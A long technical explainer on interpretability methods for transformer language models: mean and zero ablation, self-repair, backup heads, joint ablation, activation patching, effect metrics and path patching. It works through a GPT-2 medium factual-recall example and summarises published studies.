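| Optimal vector for language prompts | 3 | 0 |

A head that writes the same "language" signal for every country can look important under zero ablation but useless when its output is replaced with its mean over language prompts. Averaging removes information about the country but keeps the signal that the question is about a language. Lv and colleagues averaged each head's output over prompts that all asked for capitals, so their test could not detect a head that wrote the same "capital" signal every time.

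Wang, Variengien and colleagues anticipated this problem when they studied the two-name prompts in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They took their averages from sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name is repeated. They also averaged separately for each sentence template, so that the replacement kept the grammatical information.

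The choice of replacement value can reverse the result of an ablation. In digit-rule experiments on Pythia models, Wang (a different author) found that zeroing the heads that support the right label lowered accuracy in every case. Replacing their outputs with their averages raised accuracy on one of the two rule families, although it still lowered the model's average preference for the right label.

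### The total effect of a head

When an experimenter ablates a head and lets the rest of the model respond, the change in the answer is the head's total effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write it for a prompt $u$ as

$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(h = \tilde{h})) - Y(u)$$

where $Y$ is the logit of the answer. For the direct effect, they make the same replacement but hold every other component at its original value, so that only the head's own contribution changes.

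In the earlier toy example, the loss of 3 after removing head A was a total effect, of which 2 was direct. The direct and indirect parts can also have opposite signs. If a head adds 1 to the logit of "French" but causes a later MLP to subtract 0.7, its total contribution is 0.3.

The total effect of L7H14 would therefore combine any direct support for languages with any effect on L14H7, MLP17 and everything else downstream.

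### When the mover head weakens too

Suppose that when L7H14 is ablated, "French" becomes less likely and L14H7 attends less to "France". Nothing else differed between the runs with and without the ablation, so the ablation caused the change in L14H7. More evidence is needed to show that L14H7 normally relies on information about the relation from L7H14.

The replacement itself may have disturbed L14H7. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that ablation can create internal states that no input would produce, and that a model may behave erratically in them. One can test this by using L7H14's output on "The official language of Brazil is" as the replacement, since it should still contain the relation. If L14H7 weakens as much as before, missing relation information is probably not the cause.

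L7H14 might also write much the same vector whatever the question. Wang and colleagues point out that later components may rely on a component's average output as a constant. Removing that constant could weaken L14H7 even if the constant carries no information about the relation. GPT-2 also normalises the residual stream before each attention layer, so removing a large vector changes the scale of everything L14H7 reads. Replacing L7H14's output with its mean over many relations keeps the constant part. If L14H7 then works normally, its earlier weakness was probably due to the missing constant.

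Even if L14H7 does lack relation information, L7H14 may not have supplied it directly. The model has 96 other heads and seven MLPs between the two. For example, L7H14 could affect a head in layer 10, whose output L14H7 then reads. Ordinary ablation can't distinguish this indirect path from a direct connection because it recomputes all the components in between.

L14H7 may also account for little of the drop in the logit of "French". If that logit falls by 2 but L14H7's contribution to it falls by only 0.1, most of the loss came from somewhere else. The experimenter can't see this from attention alone, so they should measure L14H7's output as well.

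### Self-repair

Ablation can also underestimate a head's normal contribution, because later components may compensate for its loss. McGrath and colleagues studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact. They ablated one layer at a time at the final position, replacing the layer's output with its output on each of 15 other prompts. They measured how much each later layer added to the logit of the model's original top answer.

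McGrath and colleagues found that in most layers, ablation did less damage than the loss of the layer's direct contribution alone would cause, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. When they ablated the heads of layer 18 on one prompt, for example, the heads of layer 20 contributed more than before. They call this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

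Late MLPs also contributed to the recovery. They normally lower the score of the leading answer, but they lower it less when an attention layer that promotes that answer is missing. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so an ablation that removed a direct contribution of 1 would lower the logit by only about 0.3.

More of the response came from attention after ablations in earlier layers, but by layer 23 of 32, almost all of it came from the MLPs. At that layer, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the response. The relationship was much weaker in early layers, where ablation had large total effects but the layers had almost no direct effect.

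McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda tested individual heads on ordinary text, in several models including GPT-2 medium. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is –0.2 – (–0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the prediction improved when the head was removed.

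Part of the repair comes from the layer normalisation before unembedding. If ablation lowers its scale factor from $S$ to $S'$, every remaining contribution grows. When no other component responds, the change in the correct token's logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 12, measured relative to the average token, and the head contributes 0.2. If zeroing the head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02, normalisation adds 0.24 and the missing contribution subtracts 0.204, so the logit rises by 0.036 and the head seems harmful. If resampling makes the ratio only 1.005, the logit falls by 0.141 and the head seems useful.

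Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even when the head's own contribution was positive. Only normalisation could have caused this, because the last layer's MLP runs in parallel with its heads and doesn't receive their output. Across models, normalisation offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. They treat this figure as rough because it covers only the tokens where each head contributed most, and because they capped each token's percentage at 100.

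Individual MLP neurons explain another part of self-repair. Some neurons subtract from the score that an earlier head has raised, and they subtract less when that head is ablated. In Llama-7B, the neuron with the largest response made up for at least 10% of head L30H8's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens examined. Different neurons respond on different prompts, so disabling the same few neurons each time can't prevent self-repair.

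These findings mostly concern later heads that contribute directly to the answer. L7H14 may act mainly through other heads, and Rushing and Nanda say it is unclear whether their explanations extend to such indirect effects. The 70% figure therefore cannot be used to correct the result of ablating L7H14.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues had already found self-repair among the name mover heads of GPT-2 small. When they ablated all of these heads at once, other heads took over the copying, so the correct name's lead over the repeated name shrank by only 5%.

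They selected the eight heads with the largest direct influence after the ablation and called them backup name mover heads. In the intact model, four of these behaved much like ordinary name movers. Two copied both names equally, one favoured the first mention of the repeated name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that disables random parts of a network. A model trained this way may learn to work without the missing parts. But the Chinchilla model showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break components and favor models that can cope with the loss.

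Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may be able to perform the same task, and that a later head performs it only if it has not already been done. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the main name movers normally read, the backup heads began copying names. On more general text, some did so with nothing ablated. In GPT-2 medium, adding head L21H1's own output to its input reduced its contribution, as would happen if the head were less active when its input indicated that the task was already done. Rushing and Nanda call this explanation speculative and note that the model does not seem to compensate for the loss of some heads, such as those that continue repeated sequences.

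A similar arrangement could hide a mover head's role in factual recall. If ablating L14H7 barely affected "French", L20H6 or another later head might have taken over. The experimenter could check by measuring how much each later head adds to "French" before and after the ablation.

### Ablating two heads together

A null result from ablating one head is weak evidence that the head does nothing. Later components may have compensated, another head may already have supplied the same information, or the replacement activation may have preserved that information. Ablating two heads separately and then together can distinguish some of these cases.

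Let $L_A$ and $L_B$ be the drops in the answer's logit without head A and without head B, and $L_{AB}$ the drop without both. The interaction is

$$I = L_{AB} - L_A - L_B$$

In these made-up cases, the intact model gives "French" a logit of 8:

| Arrangement | Without A | Without B | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B contribute separately | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Either A or B is enough | 8 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
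| A acts only through B | 6 | 5 | 5 | –2 |
| A supports "French" and B opposes it | 6 | 10 | 8 | 0 |

If either of two heads is enough on its own, ablating just one gives a null result, and only ablating both shows that they matter. This could happen if L7H14 and another early head both signalled "language" to L14H7. Pairing L7H14 with each of the other 223 heads before layer 14 would take only 223 joint ablations per prompt. But this search would miss a signal sent by three heads, because the third would still send it when the other two were ablated.

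A positive interaction can occur whether head B was already active or became active only after head A was ablated, so the experimenter has to compare B's output with and without A to tell which happened. If B's output stays the same, the heads were redundant from the start. If B contributes more without A, it is compensating for the loss of A.

If head A affects the answer only through head B, ablating A lowers the answer's logit no further once B has been ablated. This pattern would appear if L7H14 affected the answer entirely by activating L14H7, but it could also appear if neither head influenced the other. Suppose B adds 1 to the logit on its own, and a later MLP adds 2 when both A and B have written to the residual stream. Removing A then lowers the logit by 2, removing B lowers it by 3, and removing both still lowers it by 3. Yao and colleagues propose a similar role for MLP17. Measuring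 B's output after ablating A distinguishes the two explanations, because that output changes only if A influences B.

The case where A supports "French" and B opposes it resembles Wang's result for Pythia-410M. In all six combinations of model and rule family, zeroing the supporting and opposing groups together changed the preference for the correct label by nearly the sum of their separate effects. The two differed by at most 0.09 in log-probability, so there was little sign that one group compensated for the other.

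Testing selected pairs or groups can still miss combinations that matter. Wang and colleagues checked their circuit by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the results. The results were close when the removed heads were a random set or a whole class. But a search for the largest mismatch found sets whose removal left the circuit and the model 3.09 apart in the logit difference between the two names, which is 3.56 in the intact model. Those sets usually mixed heads from several classes, so an experimenter would be unlikely to choose them in advance.

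### Necessary for which inputs?

An experiment on images illustrates how much a claim that heads are necessary can depend on the prompt. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma-4-26B two sample images that shared a made-up name and a pattern, such as small-large-small. The model then had to choose which of two new images should have the same name. One repeated the pattern with new objects, while the other reused the original objects in a different pattern.

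Minegishi and colleagues zeroed the heads that most supported the choice based on the pattern. They ran 30 trials with the two candidate images in both orders, which gave 60 judgements per condition:

| Heads set to zero | Pattern chosen, direct answer | Pattern chosen, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| L28H12 | 86.7% | 100% |
| L28H12, L28H7 and L19H2 | 50% | 100% |

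Without these three heads, the model could not reliably choose the pattern when it answered directly, but it succeeded every time when it wrote out its reasoning first. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning provides another route to the answer. The heads may still contribute to that route in the intact model, since the ablation shows only that the model can succeed without them.

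The experiment doesn't show how the three heads work together. Minegishi and colleagues did not report ablating L28H7 or L19H2 alone, so the larger drop could come from separate contributions or from heads that compensate for one another. They compared these heads with random ones only on a different task. The heads also may not represent the pattern itself. Minegishi and colleagues chose them by how much they affected the choice between the letters A and B, so the heads might pass on the chosen letter after other components have compared the images. Because each trial appeared in both orders, a score of 50% could come from random guessing or from always answering "A".

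An ablation of L7H14 would support a similarly limited claim. Suppose an experimenter replaced the head's output with the output it produces on matched capital prompts, and GPT-2 medium then failed on official-language questions for many countries. The head's language-specific output would be necessary for those prompts, given that replacement and an otherwise intact model. It might be unnecessary for "France's official language is", or when worked examples in the prompt make the relation clear in another way. The average might also combine countries where the model fails without the head and countries where it still answers correctly, perhaps those whose language it has learned best.

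## What activation patching can show

Activation patching copies a component's output from a run on one prompt into a run on another. In one form, counterfactual ablation, the experimenter inserts L7H14's output on a currency prompt into a run on a language prompt and checks whether "French" becomes less likely. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether L7H14's output on the language prompt can make "French" more likely on the currency prompt.

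### The procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out a standard sequence of steps. Applied to L7H14, it goes as follows:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The official language of France is" (clean) and "The official currency of France is" (corrupted). They should have the same number of tokens, so that the positions line up.
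2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save L7H14's output at every position.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, but replace L7H14's output with the saved one. Let all later components respond.
4. Compare the scores of "French" and "euro" with their scores in the two unpatched runs.
5. Repeat with other heads and other countries.

In English, "the" usually comes before "euro", so "euro" may not be the most likely next token even in the corrupted run. The experiment still works as long as switching between the two prompts clearly changes how likely "euro" is relative to "French".

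The prompts are identical up to "official", so the causal mask makes L7H14's output at the first two positions the same in both runs. The experimenter can patch the other four positions together or one at a time. An effect from patching the position of "France" alone would suggest that L7H14 changes the information later heads copy from that position. An effect from patching the final position alone would be consistent with the query route, but also with separate addition or with an MLP that combines relation and subject.

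### Choosing the corrupted prompt

Patching can only detect information that differs between the two prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but misses any that register only that the answer is a country.

| Corrupted version of "The official language of France is" | Information that patching can trace |
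|---|---|
| "The official currency of France is" | The relation |
| "The official language of Brazil is" | The subject |
| "The official currency of Brazil is" | Both, without separating them |
| The same prompt with noise added to "language" | The relation, mixed with damage from the noise |

The currency prompt is a good test of whether L7H14 signals "language". If the head responds only to the word "official", its output should barely change and patching it should do little. The same would happen if it were a topic head that signals "a fact about a country", as Yao and colleagues speculate. A null result on this pair would therefore count against a language signal but not against a country signal.

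Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, show how much the results can depend on which names in the prompt are altered. When they altered the repeated name in the two-name prompts for GPT-2 small, patching missed most of the three main name mover heads. When they altered the two names at the start instead, almost every variant of the method found all three.

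The results of activation patching depend on whether the prompt is corrupted by replacing words or by adding random noise to the embeddings. In GPT-2 XL, restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token had a peak effect two to five times as large after adding noise as after replacing the subject. This may be partly because noise creates inputs unlike any the model was trained on. On the two-name prompts, the name mover heads normally give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. When the names' roles were swapped, these heads attended to the other name, which was now the correct one. When noise was added, their attention was split between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21.

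This disruption also obscured how one group of heads influences another. Earlier heads, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues call S-inhibition heads, steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Restoring these heads' values fully reversed the effect of exchanging the names (1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but reversed only 0.49 of the effect of noise. Noise on "language" could cause the same problem in GPT-2 medium. If the noise stopped L14H7 from reading "France" normally, restoring L7H14 might have little effect even if L7H14 usually activates L14H7. Heimersheim and Nanda add that the result is very sensitive to the amount of noise, because the model can still find the answer with slightly too little noise.

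### Two directions of patching

Copying clean values into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer. Copying corrupted values into a clean run tests whether the clean values are necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda use two logical structures to explain why these tests find different components. Suppose "French" depends on heads A and B, and both outputs change with the relation:

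| Structure | Clean A into the corrupted run | Corrupted A into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are both needed (AND) | No effect, because B is still corrupted | "French" is lost |
| Either A or B is enough (OR) | "French" returns | No effect, because B is still clean |

The results for B are the same. Corrupted values in a clean run therefore reveal both heads in an AND structure, and clean values in a corrupted run reveal both in an OR structure. (A figure caption in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) pairs the directions and structures the other way round, which does not fit this logic.)

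If another early head duplicated L7H14's signal, copying L7H14's clean output into the currency run would reveal its role, whereas joint ablation would require finding the other head first. Null results from both restoring and corrupting a head are stronger evidence that it does not matter than a null result from either alone, but they are not proof. If any two of three heads were enough, restoring one would be too little and corrupting one would leave two intact, so neither test would detect any of them.

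The choice of prompts also affects what information the patch has to restore. Producing "French" presumably requires information about both France and language. The currency prompt still has France as its subject, so restoring the relation could be enough. If the corrupted prompt asked about Brazil's currency, restoring only the relation could at best produce "Portuguese".

Restoring a late component can make it seem independent of earlier components when it isn't, because its saved output comes from the clean run, where every earlier component had its clean value. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Restoring the neuron is enough to produce "Prize", although the neuron depended on the head in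 the clean run. Similarly, L14H7's clean output might restore "French" by itself but could already include the effect of L7H14.

### Measuring the effect

Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the difference between two logits. Here, let $\mathrm{LD}$ be the logit of "French" minus the logit of "euro". The normalised effect is

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

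A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it restored the full difference. Suppose the logits of "French" and "euro" are 14 and 9 in the clean run, 10 and 13 in the corrupted run, and 11 and 12 after patching. The differences are 5, –3 and –1, so

$$R = \frac{-1 - (-3)}{5 - (-3)} = 0.25$$

To see how other measures treat the same change, suppose that four heads each add 2 to the difference and that the vocabulary contains only these two words:

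| Heads restored | Logit difference | $R$ | Probability of "French" | Rank of "French" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | –3 | 0 | 5% | 2 |
| One | –1 | 0.25 | 27% | 2 |
| Two | 1 | 0.50 | 73% | 1 |
| Three | 3 | 0.75 | 95% | 1 |
| Four | 5 | 1 | 99% | 1 |

The heads contribute equally, but the second raises the probability by 46 points and the fourth by only 4. Measured by rank, only the second appears to contribute. Heimersheim and Nanda found similar distortions in GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Rank jumped around layer 15 as the answer passed the last few tokens ranked above it, while a modest rise in the logit difference around layer 17 produced a sharp rise in probability.

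Measuring effects by probability can also miss heads that oppose the answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. They counted a head as harmful only if it lowered the probability by at least about 0.027. L11H10, which is known to oppose the correct name, lowered it by 0.022, so the probability metric missed this head, although the logit difference detected it.

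But the logit difference can rise when a patch merely damages the model. If patching lowered the logits of both "French" and "euro" to 8 in the example above, $R$ would be 0.375 even though the logit of "French" had fallen from 10. Reporting the two logits separately would show this drop.

$R$ also does not measure a head's share of the total, because a head can restore the whole difference without producing all of it in the clean run. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) patched single heads at the final position of GPT-2 small, again on the two-name prompts. L9H9 alone gave a recovery of 1.02, but L9H6 and L10H0 also had substantial positive effects, and L10H7 had a strongly negative one.

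The measured effect of a patch depends on which word "French" is compared with. If L7H14 simply promotes every language, copying its clean output into the currency run would raise "French" relative to "euro" but leave "French" minus "Portuguese" roughly unchanged. If "French" also gained on "Portuguese", a later component with information about France probably responded to the patch. That component could be L14H7 or an MLP, but the experimenter would first have to check that L7H14's own output did not already raise "French" more than "Portuguese". This comparison is best left unnormalised, because if "French" minus "Portuguese" barely differs between the clean and corrupted runs, dividing by that small gap would exaggerate any effect.

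### Moving a question between prompts

In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) used patching to transfer a whole question from one prompt to another. They call the question the "request" and the material it applies to the "context". In one experiment, the source prompt contained a request for the city in a story, while the destination prompt contained a different story and a different request. They copied the residual stream at the final position from the source to the destination, one layer at a time.

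In Pythia-2.8b, copying the activation from the source prompt into the destination prompt before layer 13 did not change the model's answer to the destination prompt. Copying it after layer 27 made the model give the source prompt's answer. When it was copied at layers 15 and 16, the model answered the source prompt's question using the destination prompt's story, and named the city in that story as accurately as it normally answers such questions.

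Variengien and Winsor repeated this with 18 models, from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, on tasks that included translation, code and factual recall. They kept the 106 combinations of model and task where the model was at least 70% accurate without patching. In 98 of them, the patched model assigned the combined answer at least 70% of the probability it normally assigns to correct answers. This count uses the best layer for each combination, so it doesn't show that every middle layer would work.

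The transplant also worked between prompts with the question before the story and prompts with the question after it, so it does not depend on matching wording. The clearest exception was a task in which large models had to continue a repeated pattern of random letters. Variengien and Winsor suggest that these models process the request and retrieve the answer in overlapping layers, so no layer would separate the two steps.

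Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024), in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, ran a similar experiment on facts. Their prompts had the form "Given France, the language of this one is". They replaced the vectors at the final position in every layer up to a chosen one. Only the last replacement affects the next-token prediction, because each replacement overwrites the result of the earlier ones, so the intervention is essentially the same as Variengien and Winsor's.

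Suppose the source asks for France's language and the destination for Brazil's currency. If only the relation moves, the answer should be "Portuguese". If the subject moves too, it should be "French". The table gives the share of each outcome for three of the ten relations:

| Last layer replaced | Outcome | Language | Currency | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Only the relation moves | 0% | 0% | 0% |
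| | Subject moves too | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5–8 | Only the relation moves | 4.8% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| | Subject moves too | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 9–17 | Only the relation moves | 85.5% | 91.3% | 88.3% |
| | Subject moves too | 4.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| 18–32 | Only the relation moves | 2.6% | 6.3% | 3.3% |
| | Subject moves too | 97.5% | 95.3% | 94.1% |

Across all ten relations, the transplant success rate for layers 9–17 was 82% to 91%. The paper studies Mistral-7b-instruct and Llama2-7b-chat but does not specify which model these figures describe. Wang, Whyte and Xu used only facts the models already recalled correctly, so the rates do not measure how often a transplant would work on an arbitrary fact.

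These prompts put the subject first, unlike the France prompt. When Wang, Whyte and Xu put the relation first and used noise to trace its effect, the relation's effect still appeared at the final position before the subject's, but the gap was less clear. Grammatical tasks, such as forming a past tense, showed the reverse order. The word to be changed had an effect from the first layer, and the relation's effect built up gradually.

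Two other results suggest that a transplant can succeed when the relation comes first. Wang, Whyte and Xu inserted relation vectors into runs on questions such as "What is the currency of Germany?" The models answered according to the inserted relation 87% of the time for languages and 90% for currencies. Adding a written correction to the question worked only about 13% of the time in both cases. Variengien and Winsor's factual prompts included "On which continent did Muhammad Ali live?", where "continent" comes before the name.

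The transplants are also evidence about the value route. If the model had to add "language" to the vector at "France" before it could retrieve "French", replacing only the final position's vector should fail to produce "French", because the vector at "France" would still carry information about currency. The transplants suggest that many models do not need this step, although GPT-2 medium might use it.

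*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* treats the transplant of relations as established, but it trains probes and does not repeat the transplant. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* reports the opposite result for tasks that models infer from examples, so whether intervening at one position succeeds may depend on how the prompt specifies the task.

### Narrowing down the source

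A successful transplant shows that the vector at the final position contains usable information about the relation, but not which head put it there. In GPT-2 medium, transplanting the vector that L14H7 reads at that position would carry over the output of every earlier component, so the transplant could work perfectly even if L7H14 contributed nothing.

Patching each head separately would narrow the search, but the separate effects need not add up to the effect of patching the heads together. When Zhang and Nanda restored several neighbouring MLP layers together in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was typically at least 20% larger than the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone.

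An experimenter might go further and patch only one direction within a head's output, such as a supposed "language" direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warn that such a patch can change the answer through a pathway that the model does not normally use. To see how, suppose L7H14's output consists of two numbers:

- The first is 2 on language prompts and –2 on currency prompts, but no later component reads it.
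- The second would favour "French" if it were positive, but it is 0 on all ordinary prompts.

The whole outputs are therefore (2, 0) for language and (–2, 0) for currency, and exchanging them has no effect on the answer. Suppose the experimenter patches only the diagonal direction (1, 1). To match the language output along that direction, the patch adds 2 to each number of the currency output, which gives (0, 2). The second number is now positive, so "French" becomes more likely. The direction appears to carry the relation and affect the answer, but in ordinary runs only the first number carries the relation, and neither number affects the answer.

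Makelov, Lange and Nanda call this an interpretability illusion and report examples from the two-name task and from factual recall. In a reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that some reasonable explanations would also count as illusions under this definition, and that the reported cases result from how the directions were trained and tested. The two groups disagree about how to define the problem and how often it occurs in practice. The arithmetic of the example holds either way, and it is a reason to patch the head's whole output as well. If only the chosen direction has an effect, the experimenter should check whether that effect relies on values that never occur in ordinary runs.

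### Finding out what responded

Variengien and Winsor examined Pythia-2.8b more closely to see which components respond to a transplanted question. They transplanted questions about a character's name into prompts that asked for the season of a story. The average probability of the character's name rose to 0.69, compared with 0.85 when the source prompts asked for a name in the usual way. The season's probability fell almost to zero.

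Later heads that had attended to the season stopped, and others began attending to the name. The second group's attention to the name was on average only 7% weaker than when the question was about the name, and their direct contribution to the answer was 11% smaller. Information at the final position can therefore change what later heads attend to, as the query route requires. In this task, however, the heads can copy the answer from the story, whereas L14H7 has to produce "French" from "France".

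Redirecting attention alone did not reproduce the transplant's effect. Variengien and Winsor kept the question about the season but gave every head the attention pattern over the story that it would have had for a question about the name. The name's average probability reached only 0.14, and the MLPs contributed less than they did when the question was about the name. Variengien and Winsor speculate that later MLPs detected the mismatch between the question and the retrieved word, but did not test this. If GPT-2 medium behaves similarly, L7H14 could increase L14H7's attention to "France" without producing "French", because MLP17 might also need the relation.

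The components that contributed most to the answer also varied between prompts, and two prompts shared only 18% of them on average. Repeating the measurement on the same prompt with different corrupted prompts gave an overlap of 83%, so most of this variation came from the prompts themselves. Some heads contributed only for a particular city, as L22H9 did for Cusco. L14H7 might likewise matter for France but not for Brazil, and an average over many countries could hide its role.

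Patching L7H14 and measuring only the answer would not show how L7H14 relates to L14H7. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that look identical in such a test. In one, the first component affects the answer through the second. In the other, the first affects the answer directly, while the second reads the first's output and strengthens or weakens the effect. To find what controls a head's attention, they suggest measuring that attention. For L14H7, this would mean recording its attention to "France" and its output before and after patching L7H14. As with ablation, a change in either could still have come through other components, and ruling this out requires patching only the direct connection between the two heads.

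## Measuring the effect of one head on another

When an experimenter patches a head in the ordinary way, every later component can respond to the change. Path patching confines the change to chosen connections, so the experimenter can measure how much one head (the sender) affects the answer through another (the receiver). The result depends on which connections the experimenter chooses.

### Direct, indirect and path-specific effects

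The method builds on definitions that Judea Pearl set out in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). Let $s$ be the sender's output in the clean run and $s'$ its output in the corrupted run. Let $M$ be the later components that might carry the sender's effect, and $M(s)$ the values they take when the sender's output is $s$. If $Y$ is the answer's logit, the total, direct and indirect effects are

$$\begin{aligned}
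\mathrm{TE} &= Y(s', M(s')) - Y(s, M(s)) \\
\mathrm{DE} &= Y(s', M(s)) - Y(s, M(s)) \\
\mathrm{IE} &= Y(s, M(s')) - Y(s, M(s))
\end{aligned}$$

The total and direct effects are measured as in ablation, with the corrupted value as the replacement. For the indirect effect, the experimenter keeps the sender's original output but gives the later components the values they would have had if that output had been replaced. The mixed combinations in the last two lines never occur in an ordinary run, so they have to be created by patching.

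The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Suppose $M$ is a single head, and the rest of the model adds 3 to the logit of "French" only if both the sender and that head have written to the residual stream. If changing the sender also stops that head from writing, the direct, indirect and total effects all equal –3.

An indirect effect covers every route through $M$, whereas a path-specific effect covers only one. For the path from the sender to a receiver $r$ and on to the answer, it is

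$$r' = r(s', c), \qquad \mathrm{PSE} = Y(\mathrm{do}(r = r')) - Y$$

where $c$ is the clean value of everything else the receiver reads. The experimenter recomputes the receiver as if only the sender's contribution had changed, then inserts the result into a clean run.

In a made-up example, the sender outputs 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and an intermediate head copies that output. The receiver's attention to "France" is 0.4, plus 0.2 times the sender's output, plus 0.3 times the intermediate head's output. The logit of "French" is twice the sender's output plus five times the receiver's attention to "France".

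| Path along which the sender's output changes | Receiver's attention | Logit of "French" | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean run) | 0.9 | 6.5 | – |
| All paths | 0.4 | 2.0 | –4.5 |
| Sender → output | 0.9 | 4.5 | –2.0 |
| Sender → receiver → output | 0.7 | 5.5 | –1.0 |
| Sender → intermediate head → receiver → output | 0.6 | 5.0 | –1.5 |

The three separate paths account for the whole effect here because this model only adds their contributions. Suppose instead that the receiver's attention is 0.9 if it gets the signal from at least one of the two heads and 0.4 otherwise. Blocking one path to the receiver then changes nothing, while blocking both lowers the logit by 2.5. Path patching one connection at a time can therefore miss redundant signals, just as ablating one head at a time can.

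### The path patching algorithm

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to study how GPT-2 small handles prompts with two names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Their version takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and do the same.
3. Run the clean prompt again, with the sender's output replaced by its corrupted value and every other head held at its clean output. Save what the receiver would compute from its altered input.
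4. Run the clean prompt once more, insert the saved value into the receiver, and let everything after it respond. Compare the answer's score with its score in the ordinary clean run.

They averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. To measure a head's direct effect on the output, they used the final residual stream as the receiver.

The third step is possible because the residual stream is a sum. If no other component passes on the change, the receiver's altered input is

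$$x_r' = x_r - s + s'$$

so the experimenter can exchange one head's contribution and leave the rest alone. Yao and colleagues made the same exchange when they removed edges, with $s'$ set to zero.

### What to hold fixed

Wang and colleagues held the other heads fixed in the third step but recomputed the MLPs and the layer normalisation. What they call a direct path between two heads can therefore pass through MLPs. Other choices measure different effects:

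| Held at clean values between sender and receiver | Routes included |
|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | The residual stream alone |
| Heads | The residual stream and any route through MLPs |
| Nothing | Every route from the sender to the receiver |

In the example above, the effect through the receiver is –1 if the intermediate head keeps its clean value and –2.5 if the intermediate head responds. Wang and colleagues' version would also give –2.5 if the intermediate component were an MLP rather than a head.

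Holding MLPs fixed can hide a real influence if an MLP first has to convert the sender's signal into a form the receiver can use. Recomputing them includes this influence, but the measured connection may then depend heavily on an MLP. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still performed well on the two-name prompts when they disabled any single MLP except the first, but could not do the task when they disabled all the MLPs after the first. They left the role of MLPs to later work. In factual recall, the effect should be measured both with MLPs fixed and with them recomputed, because MLPs may perform much of the computation at the final position.

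Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, scored pairs of heads with a formula that holds nothing fixed between them. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and two Qwen3 models logic puzzles to solve step by step from stated facts and rules. They first used activation patching to choose the heads that most affected decisions such as which rule to apply next. For each pair of chosen heads, they then averaged the following score over prompts:

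$$S_{s \to r} = f\big(p \mid r := r(p \mid s := s(\tilde p))\big)[t] - f(p)[t]$$

Here $p$ is the clean prompt, $\tilde p$ is the corrupted one, and $f(\cdot)[t]$ is the probability of the correct token. The inner run changes the sender and records the receiver's output, and the outer run inserts that output into an otherwise clean run. In the example above, this procedure would give the larger effect, –2.5.

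In Llama-3.1-8B, the links from L11H12 and L12H3 to L19H12 were among the strongest for checking a rule's conditions. At least six layers lie between these senders and the receiver, so other heads could have relayed the information. The formula also replaces the receiver's whole output, so it cannot separate a change in where the receiver attends from a change in what it copies.

Nguyen and colleagues checked their choice of heads by setting those heads, about 3% of each model's total, to zero. Accuracy on the steps of their synthetic puzzles fell almost to zero, far lower than after zeroing random heads. Performance on a test of general knowledge also fell more than with random heads. This is good evidence that the heads matter, but it doesn't test the links between them, because zeroing a head removes all its effects at once.

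The experimenter also has to decide whether components after the receiver can respond to the change. If they can, they may partly compensate for it. Holding them at their clean values limits the measurement to the receiver's direct contribution to the answer.

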